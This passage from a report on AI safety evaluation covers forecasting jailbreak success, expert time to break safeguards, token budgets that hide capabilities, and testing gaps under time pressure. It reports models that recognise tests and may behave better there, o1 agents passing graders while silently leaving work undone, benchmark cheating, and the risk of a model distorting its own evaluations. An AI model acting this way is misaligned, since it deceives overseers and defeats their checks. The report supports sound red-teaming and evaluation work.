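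Feng and colleagues use a small test of n tries to forecast the result of a larger attack of N tries. They measure the share of requests that n tries break, estimate α from the same data, and multiply the unbroken share by (n/N)ᵅ. This mostly avoids the need to estimate C. If 100 tries broke 80% of the requests and α is 0.4, the unbroken 20% should shrink to about 8% after 1,000 tries.

The researchers tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using three automated attackers, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two automated judges, for twelve combinations in all. They ran every request 10,000 times in each combination to establish the true figures. They then drew 100 tries per request and used them to predict what share of the requests would be broken within 1,000 tries. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. In the worst case, the method predicted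 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%.

A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the basic formula, was off by 12.04 points on average because it assumes that any request that never succeeded in the sample never will. A request with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row, but most such requests would succeed at least once in 1,000 tries.

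The experiments also showed that ranking attack methods by a single try can give the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method succeeded on fewer requests than another on the first try but on more by the fifteenth. A team that made only a few tries per request would have identified the wrong method as the more dangerous.

A team that can make only a few attempts can estimate overall risk well by spreading them across many requests. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues got the most precise estimate of α from about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests, rather than more attempts at fewer requests. This approach is poor for finding one particular rare flaw, because that takes many attempts at the same request.

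The model's forecast can be too high when some requests never succeed. A Beta distribution gives every request some chance above zero, so the forecast share always climbs towards 100% as the number of tries grows, but a filter may block certain requests every time. Feng and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the whole forecast by 1 − π, where π is the fraction of requests that are unbreakable, so the forecast levels off at 1 − π. It is hard to estimate π from a small test, because a request that never succeeds looks almost the same as one that succeeds once in 10,000 tries, which has a 99% chance of never succeeding in 100 tries. In the earlier example, the uncorrected forecast for 10,000 tries is about 97%, but if 15% of the requests are unbreakable, the true figure cannot exceed 85%.

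The Beta distribution passed a statistical check in nine of the twelve combinations. In the other three, too many requests had rates near 0 or near 1, but the forecasts were still reasonably accurate. Overall, forecasts were more often too low than too high. The researchers used only one set of requests and left out the most expensive models because of their cost. The method also needs some successes, which may be hard to get against strongly defended models. If 100 tries at every request produce none, the evaluator cannot estimate α and has to use the rule of three instead.

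### Attackers who learn

Human testers break the assumption of independence in two ways. A tester who sends a thousand variations on one bad idea has made far fewer than a thousand independent attempts, because whatever defeats the first will probably defeat the rest. A tester who studies each refusal can improve the next attempt, so p rises during the search.

Learning makes the last days of a search the most valuable. If a team makes 100 attempts a day, and each attempt's chance of success starts at 0.01% and doubles every day as the team learns, the team has a 7% chance of success after three days and a 47% chance after six. If the chance per attempt were constant and still gave 47% over six days, three days would give 27%. Halving the search therefore lowers a learning team's chance of success much more than the basic formula predicts. The daily doubling is invented, and real progress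 comes in jumps, but AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 also grew stronger over a few days of work.

Fixed and adaptive attacks on the same model can produce very different results. AISI's jailbreak dates from June 2026. In July, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in 1,500 attacks, deliberately using only attacks that do not adjust to the model's replies. The two results don't contradict each other, because Anthropic may have repaired the weakness in between and AISI was attacking under different conditions. But a reader who saw only the July result would have had no reason to expect that skilled people could jailbreak the model in an afternoon.

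### The fixed cost of setup

In the invented ten-day engagement, setup and the report take a fixed four days. Halving the engagement therefore cuts the search time by five sixths, from six days to one.

The basic formula gives the effect on discovery. Suppose the team makes 1,000 attempts over its six days of searching, about 167 a day, looking for the uncommon and rare flaws from the earlier example.

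| Window | Days of search | Attempts | Chance of finding the uncommon flaw (0.5%) | Chance of finding the rare flaw (0.05%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 16 | 2,667 | Almost 100% | 74% |
| 10 days | 6 | 1,000 | 99% | 39% |
| 7 days | 3 | 500 | 92% | 22% |
| 5 days | 1 | 167 | 57% | 8% |
| 4 days | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Short engagements are also poor value. A client who pays by the day gets six days of search from a ten-day engagement but only one from a five-day engagement, so each day of search costs three times as much in the shorter one. Two separate five-day engagements give two days of search, a third of what one ten-day engagement gives for the same price.

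If a returning team can set up in one day instead of three, a five-day window leaves three days for search, and the chance of finding the rare flaw rises from 8% to 22%. Longer attempts may also raise p, but each one costs more.

### How long experts need to break safeguards

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, has some of the few public figures on how long a real search takes. AISI timed how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in two leading models released six months apart. The expert needed 10 minutes for the first model, because a publicly known weakness still worked. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. By the time the report was published, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

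The time needed to break a model's safeguards varies as much between subjects within a single model as it does between models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, described a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Developers had put most of their effort into biological misuse. The same testing period can therefore be ample or far too short, depending on the scope of the engagement. AISI also found that safeguards differed greatly between companies and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, broke very quickly. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break.

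AISI's 2026 results fall on both sides of the seven-hour figure, with about six hours for OpenAI's chatbot and more than two days on Fable 5 without a reliable jailbreak for long tasks. Hours are also an imprecise measure of the number of attempts. The Star describes the same team using a program to send one system thousands of prompts before it gave a harmful answer.

FAR.AI measured the effort in dollars. According to Timm and colleagues, finding one universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, estimates that for the two models where the search found no universal jailbreak, an attacker using the same method would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one, if one exists. The figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they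 are better for comparing models than for predicting what an attack would cost.

AISI's comparison gives only one time for each model, which is a weak basis for planning. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour, a single search that took seven hours is compatible with an average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. An eight-hour search would succeed 98% of the time if the average were 2 hours, but only 3% of the time if it were 280. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two models, since two equally hard models would differ by 40 times or more in that direction only about 2% of the time. However, AISI may have picked this pair because it showed the improvement clearly.

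If safeguards keep getting stronger, a search of fixed length will become less likely to find a flaw. If finding a jailbreak takes seven hours on average, a search lasting six eight-hour days would almost certainly find one. After another fortyfold improvement, the average would be 280 hours, and the same search would succeed about 16% of the time. The other 84% of engagements would report no jailbreak, even though a patient attacker could still break the model.

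### Time to first failure

A success rate doesn't show how much effort each success took. Medical researchers use survival analysis to study how long it takes for an event such as death or relapse to occur. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun et al., 2026) applies this method to red-teaming by recording how many attack strategies an automated attacker tries before one works. If none has worked when the budget runs out, the paper treats the run as censored, meaning that the first success lies somewhere beyond the limit. Similarly, an evaluator who searched for 48 hours without success would record "more than 48 hours" instead of "safe".

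The researchers use these records to draw a discovery curve, which shows the share of harmful tasks on which the attacker has succeeded after one strategy, after two, and so on. They add up the curve's values over the whole budget to get a single number, the Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery. Suppose two models each fail on 60% of tasks within a budget of ten strategies, so that their attack success rates are equal. If the first model's failures all come at the first strategy and the second model's all come at the tenth, the first scores 10 × 0.6 = 6 and the second scores 0.6.

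The same records give the hazard, which is the chance that the next try succeeds after all earlier ones have failed. With a fixed success rate, the hazard stays level. When requests differ in difficulty, it falls because the easier ones tend to succeed early, leaving the harder ones. Under the Beta model, the hazard at try number s is α / (α + β + s − 1). With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in their simulations, it is 9% on the first try and 0.4% on the 101st. When attackers learn, the hazard can rise. An evaluator that logs the try number of each success can check which of these assumptions fits its own work, and a rising hazard would be a strong argument against stopping early.

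Talokar and colleagues tested five models on 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways, with up to ten strategies per prompt and up to ten turns per strategy. They scored how much of each task the model completed. Cutting the limit from ten strategies to five lowered the scores by 9.4% on average, which they take as a sign that the method still works on a tight budget.

The average does not show that the smaller budget missed a larger share of the harmful behaviour in the two models that were most resistant to attack. The scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which completed the least harmful work, fell from 32.3 to 28.0 and from 34.1 to 29.7, a loss of about 13% each. The score of Qwen3-Next, which completed the most, fell from 72.7 to 67.8, a loss of about 7%. The absolute losses were all between three and five points, and the estimates are rough because there were only 44 tasks.

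## How capped computing budgets hide what a model can do

The discovery formula treats each attempt as if it ran to its natural end. In tests of ability, many attempts stop earlier because the evaluator limits how much the model may do. The usual limit is a token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, counted in tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). Evaluators also cap the number of turns, the running time or the money spent. Caps keep tests affordable and comparable, but an attempt may fail only because it reached a cap.

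### Why the longest tasks fail first

An AI agent breaking into a test network runs a command, reads the output and decides what to try next. Each round uses tokens, so a task with more steps needs a larger budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* covers 289 software and hacking tasks, and compares the fewest tokens any agent needed for each with the time a skilled person would take. Tokens rise as a power of human time, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, though individual tasks vary widely. AISI also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These figures rise faster than the exponent implies, so they are at best a very rough guide.

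Suppose three tasks need 0.5 million, 2 million and 10 million tokens. Under a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a capable model can finish the two shorter tasks but fails the longest one every time. After 100 such failures, the rule of three puts the success rate below 3%. That bound applies only to attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens.

AISI saw capped budgets hide what models could do in The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI now estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it (14 in an earlier report). No model that AISI tested completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

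Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for spending more on compute. A larger task contains more work, so it costs more, as it would with a human worker. An evaluator can also spend more on the same task to get a better result, for instance through extra checking, but the returns level off for a model of a given ability. A cap that rules out the extra checking lowers the model's chances of success, while a cap too small for the work itself makes success impossible.

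### AISI's study of seven benchmarks

The broadest evidence comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by AISI. The researchers ran six models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five public benchmarks. They added AISI's existing results on two hacking tests, one covering ten models and the other five.

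On the public benchmarks, each model attempted every task five times under each of two feedback conditions. The first condition confirmed only that an answer had been saved, while the second reported whether it was correct and ended the run at the first fully correct answer. Models could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run stopped if a judge model found that the last three or more were equivalent. When a run grew too long for the model's context window, the model summarised its earlier steps and continued.

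| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks | Typical published budget (tokens) | Cap in the study (tokens) | Average gain from the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
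| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many subjects | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (hard set) | Clinical reasoning | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| AISI's hacking exercises | Short, separate hacking problems | 71 | Not given | 50 million | Not calculated; all ten models still improving at the cap |
| The Last Ones | A long network attack | 1 | Not given | 100 million | Not calculated; three of five models still improving at the cap |

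The gains vary widely between models, and on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam the spread is almost as large as the average gain. FrontierMath also has only twelve tasks. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the larger budget added 15.5 points for models that were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 points for models that were not.

The scoring was generous because it counted a run as solved if any of its answers was correct, even if the model had no way of knowing which one. Scores fell on most benchmarks when only the first or last answer counted. The generous rule suits hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but it suits open-ended questions less well because a user who receives ten different answers still has to choose one.

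Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. They used fewer tokens on some benchmarks but not on others. An evaluator who keeps last year's cap may therefore underestimate the newest model more than older ones.

### Why AISI reports both 1% and 25% for software

AISI's blog post reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks, much larger than the paper's 1.3 and 0.3 points, because the figures start from different budgets. The blog post measures the rise from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The paper starts at the top of the typical published range (7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro), where the models have already made most of the gain. An evaluator who stops at 1 million tokens therefore misses a lot, but raising the TerminalBench budget beyond 7 million adds about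 one point.

Readers usually can't tell which of these evaluators they are dealing with. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for these benchmarks and found that 69% didn't state a token budget and 93% didn't state a cost limit.

### One long attempt or many short ones

A budget of 50 million tokens covers one attempt of that length or twenty attempts of 2.5 million each. If the task needs 10 million tokens, all twenty short attempts fail. If it needs only 1 million and each attempt has a 20% chance of success, at least one of the twenty will succeed 99% of the time. Repeated attacks on a model's safeguards often resemble the second case, since a single message may be enough to get past them.

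McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. At the full budget, splitting raised average performance by 28 points on HealthBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, where the model answers questions without tools. It added only 3 to 6 points on the software and mathematics benchmarks, where it began to help only when the total budget was close to the cap. On TerminalBench, for example, ten short runs began to do better than one long run somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens. Newer models benefited less from splitting, and the three newest models tested on FrontierMath did better with one long run.

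An evaluator short of time may prefer short attempts because they can run in parallel, but on long tasks that choice can make success impossible. A report that gives only the total number of tokens therefore leaves out an important detail, which is how those tokens were divided among attempts.

### Hacking results and time horizons

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI and the security company Irregular ran with unusually large budgets. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. That is about six tasks in a suite of 70 to 80, so the percentage is imprecise, but those six or so were among the harder tasks.

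Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds 5 points, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens adds about 22, and gaining another 22 would require raising the budget to a billion. For long attacks, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports improvements of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off.

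Budgets also affect a popular summary of progress, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model succeeds with a chosen probability. The model itself may take much more or much less time. To estimate the horizon, researchers fit a falling curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths and find where it crosses the chosen probability. A common curve is

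P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time, h is the horizon at 50% success and b sets how steeply success falls. At 80% success, the horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/b), which is a quarter of h when b is 1. Horizons at different success levels are therefore not comparable. METR's best-known figures use 50%, while AISI uses 80% in its study of budgets.

A cap turns successes on long tasks into failures, which shortens the measured horizon. AISI estimates that the frontier horizon on its hacking exercises is roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget raised one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. It also made the trend for models released over the past year about 60% steeper, which shortens the estimated doubling time by more than a third.

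The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. Fitting a curve requires failures as well as successes, and according to an AISI post quoted in METR (2026), success rates without the 2.5-million cap are so high that "time horizons become impossible to calculate". A low cap can therefore help rank models that would otherwise all score near the top, but it is a poor basis for claims about what any of them cannot do.

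### Where a larger budget adds little

On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. McFadyen and colleagues add that the flat result might also come from their simple agent software or the automated judge. Allowing more than one answer, which uses few tokens, did raise the share of HealthBench runs above a set score by 14 points, and three answers were enough for most of that gain.

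Some models reach the cap without being held back by it. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests by institutes from eight countries and the European Commission. One unnamed model, Model E, solved only about a tenth of the hacking tasks in the Cybench benchmark and used up its whole budget in about 81% of its failed runs. Still, doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no further successes, and the researchers concluded that the model was using its tokens on unproductive approaches. A second model usually gave up before the limit. For both models, returns were already diminishing before 1 million tokens.

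This conflicts less with AISI's hacking results than it seems to. AISI says that many models levelled off quickly until November 2025 and that newer ones make better use of long runs. The joint exercise kept its models anonymous, so readers can't check whether they were older ones. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI-risk nonprofit MIRI, finds a plateau in every release period it examines. It also finds that the largest useful budget grows over time, so a cap that was generous for one generation of models can be too small for the next.

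The benefit of a larger budget also depends on the kind of security work. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, gave agents up to $2.10 per task and recalculated the scores as if the limit had been $0.80. On Cybench, the higher limit added 18.8 points for Claude Opus 4.8 but only 2.6 for GPT-5.5, which had solved most of its tasks cheaply. On defensive work, in which agents search security logs to reconstruct an attack, doubling the limit to $4.20 raised DeepSeek v4 Flash's score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The model searched more, but this rarely helped once it had missed the key evidence. The defensive tasks have been public since 2017, and some models earned about half the points without seeing the logs, so these scores are a doubtful measure of skill.

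*Budget Internalization* (2026) finds that training a model under a fixed token limit can improve its results within that limit but leave it less able to use a larger one. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) finds that the ranking of models can reverse as the budget changes, partly because some models do worse when they reason for longer.

### Limits set in money

Under a dollar limit, a model with expensive tokens can use fewer of them. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find a vulnerability in real software, show that it could crash the program and then repair it. With $10 and 90 minutes per task, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 37.9% of tasks and GPT-5.4 on 65.9%. Without the spending limit, Opus 4.6 reached 62.6%. Much of the difference between the capped scores came from price, so a reader who saw only those scores would overestimate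 how much more capable GPT-5.4 was.

Raising the spending limit from $5 to $10 barely changed the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the weaker model, which went from 10.4% to 10.6% of tasks. Opus 4.5 rose from 11.0% to 19.2% over the same range, and to 34.1% with no limit. More than half of Opus 4.5's capped runs had ended because the money ran out.

### What a run costs and when to pay for more

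Single runs are fairly cheap. The figures below come from AISI, The Decoder's account of AISI's tests of open-weight models, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

| Test | Limit per run | Cost per run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking exercises | 50 million tokens | About $10 on average, under $60 at most | AISI |
| Irregular's hacking challenges | 1,000 turns | Under $1 for easy ones, up to $20 for most hard ones, nearly $100 for a few | AISI |
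| AISI cyber range, Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | 100 million tokens | About $85 | The Decoder |
| AISI cyber range, GLM-5.2 | 100 million tokens | About $46 | The Decoder |
| AISI cyber range, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 100 million tokens | $1.19 | The Decoder |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | Not given | About $50 for the fastest run | Thesis9 |

Repeated runs make testing expensive. Five runs at each of 71 exercises, at $10 a run, cost about $3,550 per model, and an evaluator may have to repeat them for every new checkpoint. Each round still costs far less than the $50,000 or more that a single unpublished vulnerability can cost. When the testing window is short, time may be the tighter limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and adding computers does not shorten a run in which each step depends on the last.

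A better model can also make a task cheaper. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that, on a different set of challenges, GPT-6 Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same price per token.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In a hypothetical test of 100 attempts, a limit of $2 per attempt yields two successes for $190, or $95 each. A $10 limit yields 20 successes for $800, or $40 each. A $50 limit yields 25 successes for $3,000, or $120 each, because many hopeless runs continue for longer. By this measure, $10 is the best limit.

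That is sensible for a company deciding whether to use an agent, but it can stop a safety evaluation too early. The last five successes in the example cost $440 each, and a criminal might gladly pay that to break into a bank. An evaluator trying to show that a model cannot do something should base the budget on what a plausible attacker could spend, and should expect that money to buy more computing as token prices fall. Low-budget results are still useful for showing what an attacker with little money could do.

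A larger budget is worth paying for if the last increase still produced new successes, or if many failed runs were making progress when they reached the cap. It is probably wasted if the agents were repeating themselves or had already quit. An evaluator can save money by starting with a moderate cap and extending only the promising runs. But METR notes that an agent may plan differently if it is told its token budget. A run extended from 5 million to 50 million tokens may therefore do worse than one in which the agent was told at the start that it had 50 million.

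## What testers leave out when time runs short

Evaluators who are short of time have to drop some of the work, whereas those short of money can still run every test with a smaller token budget. Few publish a list of what they dropped, so the evidence comes mostly from remarks in system cards and one set of interviews. Testers blamed a lack of time for some of the gaps. Other documented gaps had a different cause or no stated cause, and in the latter case the link to time is an inference.

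| What testers leave out | Documented case | Is lack of time the stated cause? |
|---|---|---|
| New experiments designed for the model | Apollo Research, Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes |
| Elicitation | METR, o1-preview | Partly: METR could not set an upper limit during its period of access |
| Long conversations and multi-step tasks | AISI, Claude Fable 5; Anthropic, computer use | Yes for AISI; Anthropic gave no cause |
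| Human reading of transcripts and test code | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes, for handing some of the work to the model |
| Retesting after fixes | AISI, GPT-5.5 | No: a configuration problem |
| Testing the final version | AISI and Apollo Research, Claude Opus 4.6 | No: inferred |
| Other languages and user groups | Mostly English testing; teenagers at OpenAI | No: inferred |

### New experiments and elicitation

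Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, and miclchen notes that Apollo's testing time was shorter than the gap between these dates. Preliminary tests found no flagrant misalignment, meaning behaviour that works against what the developer and users want. But the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better there than elsewhere, so its good behaviour in Apollo's scenarios was weak evidence of how it would behave outside them.

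Apollo decided that learning much more would require substantial new experiments, which would take a long time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment. In a summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, it asked readers not to treat its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment. This was more useful than a clean report, which would have hidden the problem.

AISI had only three working days with an early version of the same model, but it did report results, probably because it already had a set of tasks ready. It found no attempts to sabotage AI safety research. The model mentioned the possibility of a test in 2.3% of AISI's interactions, down from about 11% for its two predecessors. But when AISI asked it to pick out the test from a pair of conversations, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. AISI warned that this complicated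 its findings and that it had tried a limited number of scenarios. In three days, AISI could repeat an existing test on a new model, but it could not find out whether the model was behaving differently because it recognised the test.

Anthropic investigated that question itself by dampening the model's internal representations of being in a test. It concluded that recognising tests may modestly reduce bad behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse. An outside group would need access to the model's internals to run the same experiments, so a longer window alone might not have been enough for Apollo.

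Opus 4.6 was also too capable for some existing tests to measure well. It solved nearly all of the Cybench hacking tasks when it had 30 tries at each, and Anthropic's testers saw skills that none of the company's cybersecurity tests captured.

Weak elicitation is harder to spot in a report, because a poorly set-up agent and a weak model both produce low scores. The best-documented case is METR's 2024 work on OpenAI's o1-preview. The model is long out of date, but testers still face the same difficulty. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, METR received an early version on 26 August and o1-preview on 3 September, and finished on 9 September. It first ran the model in a basic scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it. The model struggled to use the tools and respond to feedback, and it scored below models already public.

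METR then adapted the scaffold, for instance by having the agent choose among several options at each step. After a few days of this work, o1-preview matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so METR had mostly fixed a poor fit between o1-preview and the original scaffold. If METR had stopped after the first setup, it would have reported that o1-preview was weaker than its rivals.

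Even after this work, METR "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's capabilities. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and only a small proportion seemed to come from fundamental limits of the model. METR expected that more compute at run time or a little more training would improve the results further. Calling a failure fixable is partly a judgement until someone fixes it, but METR had already seen a large gain from a small effort and had no evidence that the gains had ended.

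In one of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research skill, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the company's standard one. Anthropic also surveyed 16 of its staff. None thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher with the scaffolds then available or expected soon, though some thought it might with sufficiently powerful ones. An evaluator with a week of access would probably have used a standard scaffold and missed the higher score.

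### Long tasks and unusual settings

AISI was still extending its jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 to long tasks when Anthropic released the model. This is the clearest case of time pressure cutting such testing short.

Anthropic found another gap in its standard tests. In its main behavioural audit of Opus 4.6, an AI investigator held conversations with the model and simulated whatever tools it used. In a small pilot, Anthropic instead gave the model a working desktop with a word processor and a spreadsheet program. Some kinds of misuse appeared there that were absent or much rarer in the simulated conversations. In one case the model filled a spreadsheet with detailed instructions for making mustard gas. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released more than two months earlier, behaved similarly in the same pilot, so the weakness had already reached the public. Anthropic doesn't attribute the gap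 to lack of time, and it's more likely that nobody had yet built the desktop test.

Testers find some flaws only after several rounds of testing. In an open-ended audit by Anthropic, twenty AI investigators worked in parallel, pooled their findings and received twenty new directions, repeating this about fifty times. The audit gathered further evidence that Opus 4.6 reliably refused direct requests for instructions on making controlled drugs but occasionally complied when the same request used molecular formulas or looked like an advanced exam question. Extra computers can add investigators to a round, but each round starts from the results of the last, so an evaluator with half the time would have to stop after about 25 rounds.

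### Transcripts and test code

OpenAI's tests of the o1 models show what an evaluator can miss by skipping the transcripts. The models occasionally passed an automatic grader on difficult engineering tasks, such as setting up a server to run another AI model. OpenAI reports that when people inspected all the passing attempts, they found that the models had silently left major parts undone. In several attempts, the agent had used an easier model than the one the task specified. OpenAI did not count the tasks as passed. Reading all the passing attempts was manageable because there were few of them, but reading only those can't reveal when a model failed for reasons unrelated to its ability.

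Tests of behaviour need human readers even more. Anthropic's main audit of Opus 4.6 covered about 100,000 queries based on some 750 starting instructions, and an AI model graded the conversations. Anthropic says an audit of this size is certain to miss some very rare failures, and that average scores do not reliably separate erratic behaviour from a consistent harmful pattern. In an earlier exercise with deliberately misaligned models, it needed human review as well as scores to tell some dangerous models from merely unreliable ones. People who read high-scoring conversations with Opus 4.6 also found rare cases in which the model gave significant help with explosives or illegal drugs.

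Late checking does not always change results much. After release, Anthropic ran an improved cheating detector over some of its results. It found three more cheating attempts on Humanity's Last Exam, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, it found eleven unintended solutions by teams of agents, and correcting for them lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%. These errors are small in tests of general ability, but three misread transcripts could matter far more in a search for one rare and dangerous behaviour.

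Time pressure also affected how Anthropic checked its test software. The company discloses that it used Opus 4.6 extensively to "debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues under time pressure". A misaligned model could in principle use that work to distort measurements of its own abilities. Anthropic does not believe this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it considers models trained with its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent aims of their own and found no evidence of such aims in this one.

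Some of that reassurance presumably comes from tests the model had helped repair, which makes it less reliable, though AISI's separate tests also found no sabotage. Anthropic expects the risk to grow if schedules stay compressed, because teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Ordinary bugs are probably a greater danger than sabotage for now, and a hurried reviewer can miss either.

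### Fixes and final versions

Testers can retest only after they have found a flaw and the developer has repaired it, so retests come at the very end of an engagement. In the hypothetical ten-day engagement, a tester who confirms a jailbreak on day nine leaves the developer one day to repair it and no time for anyone to attack the repair. It is therefore reasonable to infer that short windows affect retests most, but the best-documented missed retest had another cause.

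AISI's red team found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-turn requests to agents. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a configuration issue in the deployed version prevented AISI from verifying the final safeguards. Neither account mentions a shortage of time, so we can only guess whether more time would have let the two organisations correct the configuration and try again.

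Without a retest, readers know that the developer responded to a flaw but not whether the response worked. Majumdar and colleagues argue that an organisation also has to verify that its fixes create no new problems, and they call red-teaming without this step "merely a performative exercise". OpenAI promises in its *GPT-5.6* system card to reproduce, fix and retest jailbreaks as people report them. It also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That is far more computing than an outside group is likely to have, but OpenAI is judging its own fixes.

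Outside evaluators often test an earlier checkpoint because waiting for the final model would leave them less time. This seems to have done no harm with Opus 4.6, since AISI later confirmed that its findings appeared representative of the final version.

OpenAI ran a near-final version of o1-preview on more than a hundred hacking challenges, with 12 attempts at each, and then found that the final version did better. The share of challenges solved rose from 26.7% to 43.0% at high-school level and from 2.5% to 7.3% at professional level, and stayed at zero at college level. OpenAI still rated the model's hacking risk as low. But an outside group that had tested only the near-final version would have reported a success rate on the professional challenges about a third of the final model's.

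To avoid underestimating dangerous abilities, Anthropic tests many checkpoints and keeps the best score that any of them achieved. Some checkpoints did better in biology and others in hacking or independent work. This method can't show whether the final model's safeguards work, because training may have strengthened or weakened them since the earlier versions.

### Languages and user groups

Majumdar and colleagues report that most testing remains limited to English and that most employees who do red-teaming have little expertise in languages, culture, history or law. Neither finding is about deadlines, but deadlines probably make the problem worse, because testing takes more work with each added language. A set of 500 prompts becomes 5,000 in ten languages, and the team needs someone who can judge the answers in each. A team with only a few days to search for failures has an obvious reason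 to stay with English.

Priorities explain some other gaps better than deadlines do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* (2026) was the company's first system card to include dedicated tests of how its models treat users under 18, almost four years after ChatGPT's public release. OpenAI may have run similar tests earlier without publishing them, but no single short testing window could account for a gap that lasted through so many releases.

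Testers may also have only a vague idea of whom they are protecting. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming of generative AI or work closely with it. Few drew on research about users. Asked whom the testing was meant to protect, they gave answers that included teenagers, people who easily believe others, and "only consumers" of the company's own shopping platform. One engineer worked on a therapy chatbot that psychologists had helped to design, but their advice had not shown how users would react. The psychologists' standard questionnaires often confused or annoyed people when an AI administered them, so the team shortened them.

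### Other pressures on testers

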